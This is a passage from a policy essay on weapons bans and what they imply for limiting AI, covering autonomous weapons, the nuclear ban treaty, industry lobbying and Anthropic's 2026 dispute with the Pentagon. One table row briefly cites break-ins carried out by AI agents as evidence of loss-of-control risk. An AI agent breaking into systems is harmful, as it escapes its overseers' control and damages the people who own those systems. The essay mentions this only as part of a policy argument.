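Opponents of a treaty already use the humanitarian argument against it, saying that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Whether they would depends partly on how often armies attack. Suppose pilots hit civilians by mistake in 5 of every 100 strikes and machines in only 2. If an army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100 because it no longer needs a pilot for each drone, mistaken strikes rise from 5 to 6. Supporters of the weapons tend to count errors per strike, while critics worry about the total over a war. Neither side has good evidence, since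 nobody has published reliable error rates for autonomous attacks in battle.

Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. A weapon that selects a person from sensor data, they argue, reduces that person to a data point, and this wrongs a soldier as much as a civilian. Better software would not help. They answer three objections:

- To the objection that the dead are equally dead whoever kills them, they reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society whose soldiers no longer carry the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms.
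- To the objection that dignity is vague, they reply that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, and lawyers use them anyway.
- To the objection that the CCW deals with the laws of war, in which dignity matters less, they reply that campaigners can take the argument to the General Assembly.

The reply about vagueness is not quite enough. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog, examines what it means to call these weapons incompatible with dignity, and considers the Kantian idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. But artillery crews also fire at people they never see, and few critics say a shell violates its victims' dignity in a way a bullet doesn't. A defender of the dignity objection can answer that a gunner at least decides to fire at those people, but then the objection depends on how much a person must know and decide, which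 is the question that has divided the CCW. Sharkey (2018) reviews these criticisms and distinguishes dignity arguments from those about legal compliance and global stability. In a passage that Rosert and Sauer quote, she accepts that appealing to dignity has some advantages for campaigners because it provokes "a strong visceral response".

Dignity is therefore a more durable argument than civilian harm, but it is even harder to picture. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2013 and 71 percent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in 2018. This shows that the public is receptive, but the governments blocking a treaty have not changed their positions.

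The ICRC has combined the two approaches. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a humanitarian aim but also reflects the belief that no machine should choose a human target. In a joint appeal in October 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General called such targeting "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 (quoted in Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*). Human Rights Watch extends the argument to policing. It doubts that a machine could tell a peaceful protester from a violent one, and warns that the mere threat of such weapons could frighten people away from demonstrations.

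The combined argument has helped win large majorities at the UN, but the main opponents can still reject a ban without much political damage. Defending blinding lasers meant defending the blinding of people, whereas a government that defends autonomous weapons can say it is protecting civilians, and its critics can't yet prove otherwise.

### The nuclear ban treaty

No weapon has a stronger humanitarian case against it than the nuclear bomb. The harm is visible and specific, and survivors have described it for eighty years. At the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026, Setsuko Thurlow recalled the bombing of Hiroshima, which she witnessed at 13. Her sister and her sister's four-year-old child begged for water until they died. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, addressed the delegates as a doctor on behalf of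 IPPNW (2026).

States adopted the treaty in 2017 after a campaign that deliberately shifted discussion from deterrence to the weapons' effects on people. It prohibits developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join, saying the treaty ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary.

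The humanitarian case against nuclear weapons did not convince nuclear-armed states that their armies could avoid the harm without losing much. Officials in those states don't deny that the weapons are horrible, but many of them think the horror prevents an attack. Even the most successful humanitarian campaign against these weapons therefore now depends partly on a security argument. The ban treaty's review conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called the weapons a threat to the security of every state, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports.

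This is a harder test than a preemptive ban would face, because the nuclear powers had built their defence policies around the weapons decades before the treaty. South Africa dismantled its arsenal around 1990, long before the campaign, so its decision is not evidence of the campaign's influence. The treaty may still help victims. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on an international mechanism to assist people harmed by nuclear use and testing, though they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. However, the world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly told the conference that the total would probably grow.

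### Public fear of AI

Advocates of limits on AI use several kinds of warning, and each supports a different rule.

| Warning | Harm so far | Rule it most directly supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | None | A ban on superintelligence |
| Developers could lose control of AI | Break-ins by AI agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face | Limits on agents and on AI that improves itself |
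| AI is already hurting people | Identifiable victims, for example of fake sexual images | Bans on particular uses, and duties on companies |

Extinction is the gravest of these harms and the hardest to picture. It has no victims who could testify, and experts who fear it disagree about how it would happen. Loss of control is more concrete. It may also persuade officials more because they would be among those who lost power, which makes it partly a security argument. But the incidents so far are mostly stories about computers breaking into other computers, which do not shock people the way a blinded soldier does.

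Many Americans are still worried. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). These polls don't show how much people would give up for a ban or whether the issue would change their vote, and someone who is "somewhat" concerned may rarely think about it.

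This concern has not produced a ban on any AI capability. Congress has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill, and the laws that have passed, such as California's SB 53, mainly require developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. Politicians may have passed these laws for other reasons, so the polls are weak evidence that public fear has influenced governments.

Lawmakers have acted faster and more firmly when they could meet the victims. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. She and other victims campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. In California, parents whose teenage children had killed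 themselves told legislators about the children's long conversations with companion chatbots, and the state adopted rules for these programs that October.

Both laws probably passed for other reasons besides the victims. Hardly anyone defends fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, and a country that bans them gives up no advantage over China. The laws also regulate how companies and individuals use AI, and leave them free to build more capable systems. A campaign for a ban on superintelligence can cite these cases as evidence that AI companies are careless, but can't easily argue that its ban would have prevented them.

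Humanitarian framing is thus weakest when a ban would be most preemptive, because the victims who would persuade governments do not exist yet. The ICRC got around this by using a photograph of soldiers blinded in 1918. AI researchers and company leaders tried something similar in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But pictures of Hiroshima or a hospital ward don't show what a superintelligence would do to people, whereas the photograph of the soldiers showed roughly what a laser would do.

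## Industry interest

Governments considering a ban hear from the firms that would lose business as well as from victims and campaigners. How hard those firms resist depends mainly on three questions:

- How much revenue would the ban remove?
- How few firms would bear the loss? A loss of $1 billion spread over a thousand firms costs each of them $1 million, which would hardly pay for a lobbying campaign. If only two firms bear it, each has $500 million at stake.
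- Would an exemption protect the rest of their business?

A firm's public statements are weak evidence of what it will do, because they are easy to make. Its lobbying is better evidence of which laws it would accept, and its contracts show what money it will turn down. In the arms trade, the industry's interest is also hard to separate from the government's, because the government is usually the main customer and sometimes owns the manufacturer, as China did with Norinco.

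### Laser weapons and laser rangefinders

Several American firms worked on laser weapons. Martin Marietta developed the vehicle-mounted Stingray, while Allied-Signal, McDonnell-Douglas and Lockheed Sanders competed to make a portable weapon, according to Peters. Lockheed Sanders won the production contract for the rifle-mounted laser in August 1995. It was worth $16.8 million and covered 50 weapons and 25 low-power training versions. (McCall gives $12 million for the first 20 weapons, with the rest to follow.)

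The contractors kept whatever they had earned from the $400 million or more of government research money. They stood to lose future production, mainly the planned $275 million programme for the rifle-mounted laser. Much of that loss fell on one company, because Lockheed and Martin Marietta had merged in March 1995. But the whole programme, which would have run for several years, was worth about 1.2 percent of Lockheed Martin's 1995 sales of nearly $23 billion.

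The exemption for rangefinders and target designators protected a much larger market. Rangefinders were standard equipment on tanks and artillery, and the Pentagon counted thirty countries involved in military uses of lasers. McCall cites a report that the Soviet Union alone had some 50,000 rangefinders on vehicles and guns. Lockheed Martin itself made the target designator on the Apache helicopter. The ban may have helped some firms, because the duty to take precautions against blinding favoured the "eye-safe" rangefinders that engineers in Canada, Norway and the United States were developing.

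Manufacturers had little reason to fight the ban because the market was small, and most of the resistance came from army lawyers and defence ministries. But the market was small partly because armies had ordered so few of the weapons, so the case doesn't show that industry interest mattered independently of military utility.

### Chemical companies and the 1993 convention

American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, even though it would bring international inspectors into their factories.

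In 1926 the American Chemical Society and parts of the chemical industry helped stop the US Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol on poison gas, which the United States did not join until 1975. By the 1980s no large American chemical company depended on selling poison gas, and many wanted nothing to do with it. In 1990 the two American makers of thionyl chloride, which the Army needed to make nerve gas, refused to sell it for that purpose.

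The convention also let companies continue their ordinary business. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so a factory may still make thiodiglycol for ink but not for mustard gas. The industry's trade association advised negotiators for years, helped arrange trial inspections, and pressed for procedures to protect trade secrets. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

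Drug companies had no comparable export sales at risk when diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their American trade association opposed routine visits to their plants in the years before the talks failed in 2001. The difference suggests that firms will accept inspections if refusing them costs more than accepting them.

### The business of autonomous weapons

The autonomous weapons market is much larger than the laser weapons market was. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for 2026 alone. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than twenty times the cost of the whole laser programme. The comparison exaggerates what a ban would remove, because the request also covered unarmed drones, navigation and other equipment that nobody proposes to ban.

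Investors also expect sales to grow. In June 2025 the American company Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, and the German company Helsing raised €600 million. Both sell drones and the software that runs them. A narrow ban on weapons that target people would let them keep selling most of their current products, but it would reduce the growth their investors paid for.

Many people in the AI industry have asked for restrictions. After the researchers' letter of 2015, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the CCW's parties in 2017 to warn of a new arms race. In 2018, the founders of Google DeepMind were among those who pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Few of the signatories sold weapons at the time, so they gave up little by signing. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.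 OpenAI and Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for military use of their models, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Staff protests have had more effect on individual contracts than on what armies can buy. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's software labelled objects in drone video. Google let the contract lapse the following year, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

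### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a better test of what an AI company will give up. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes many of the documents from both sides.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

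In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei wrote that he based the proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and was not questioning the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

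The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who had the right to rule out Claude controlling such weapons than about whether it should do so in 2026.

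Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

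The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. In the memorandum, he also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that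 the company did not object to that use.

The point about exceptions is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because no commander wants to ask a supplier for one during a battle. The claim about sabotage is much weaker. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

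Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to the Trump administration.)

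Anthropic lost a parallel case in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In April the Washington court declined to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

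On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

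Anthropic risked much more than a $200 million agreement. It told Lin's court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had asked what the designation meant for them. Its refusal is therefore far better evidence of commitment than signing an open letter. But Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei said publicly that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that current models were not reliable enough.

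The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI, much as it had replaced Google on Project Maven. A legal ban would bind all suppliers, but companies may now hesitate to argue for one. Technology trade groups told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate.

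### What AI companies would lose

Lockheed Martin could give up a laser weapon and keep selling target designators. An AI company that depends on one family of general-purpose models, as Anthropic does, has no separate product to keep selling. The model that writes a customer's software may also be able to find security flaws and speed up AI research, so a ban on those abilities could outlaw the whole product. An exemption by purpose, which worked for chemicals that can be used to make both ink and mustard gas, would let the company keep selling the model for writing software, but the model would still have the banned abilities.

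The losses would also be large and concentrated in a few firms. In February 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, much of it for AI data centres. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. A ban that lowered those expectations would also hurt lenders and pension funds, giving governments another reason to hesitate.

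How much the leading companies would lose depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the leading AI companies would lose | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI deciding nuclear launches | Almost nothing | No particular firm |
| Ban on superintelligence, strictly defined | Future products, and some of their value to investors | Firms that are behind |
| Ban on the precursor traits in the American bill | Probably their best current models | Makers of specialised AI |
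| Training limit of 10^24 operations | The ability to train successors to their current models | Owners of large existing models, for a while |
| Licences for training the largest models | Time and the cost of compliance | Companies that can afford the licence |

AI companies have mostly supported rules that place little burden on them. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris Call, which sets no common limits.

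AI companies have been more divided over state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. Anthropic said after the bill was amended that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder successor, SB 53. Political spending is similarly split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a group with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a ban.

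On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan had defended that decision at the time, saying such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His argument is against pausing alone, so a company that accepts this argument could consistently support a ban that applied to everyone.

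### When a company might want a ban

Companies sometimes ask governments to restrict them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damage the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits. American rules alone would have left the market to foreign competitors, and DuPont hoped to sell substitutes.

AI companies could have a similar reason to support a ban. Suppose two companies split a $100 billion annual market equally, and each plans to spend $60 billion on a new model. If both build one, the market grows to $180 billion, so each earns $90 billion and keeps $30 billion after paying for its model. Under a ban on new models, each keeps $50 billion. Both would gain from the ban, although neither could afford to stop alone.

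Whether companies prefer a ban depends on how much of the money they have already committed. If each company has signed contracts for $40 billion of chips and buildings that it cannot cancel or reuse, the ban leaves it with $10 billion, and it will prefer the race. In this invented example, companies oppose a ban once each has committed more than $20 billion. Heavy borrowing has the same effect, because lenders expect repayment whether or not a ban passes.

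A freeze would also erode the leading companies' advantage, because their models would stop improving and competitors could catch up and drive prices down. The leaders would do better under a licensing system that let them continue development and kept smaller companies out. Some AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, have accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to get such rules. The companies' record only partly supports this accusation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

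Some company leaders have said they would accept a general halt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. A company can safely say this while it expects some country to refuse, just as a government can vote for a treaty it expects Russia to block. A company would show its support more convincingly by spending money to lobby for a specific ban, or by opening its data centres to the inspections such a ban would need.
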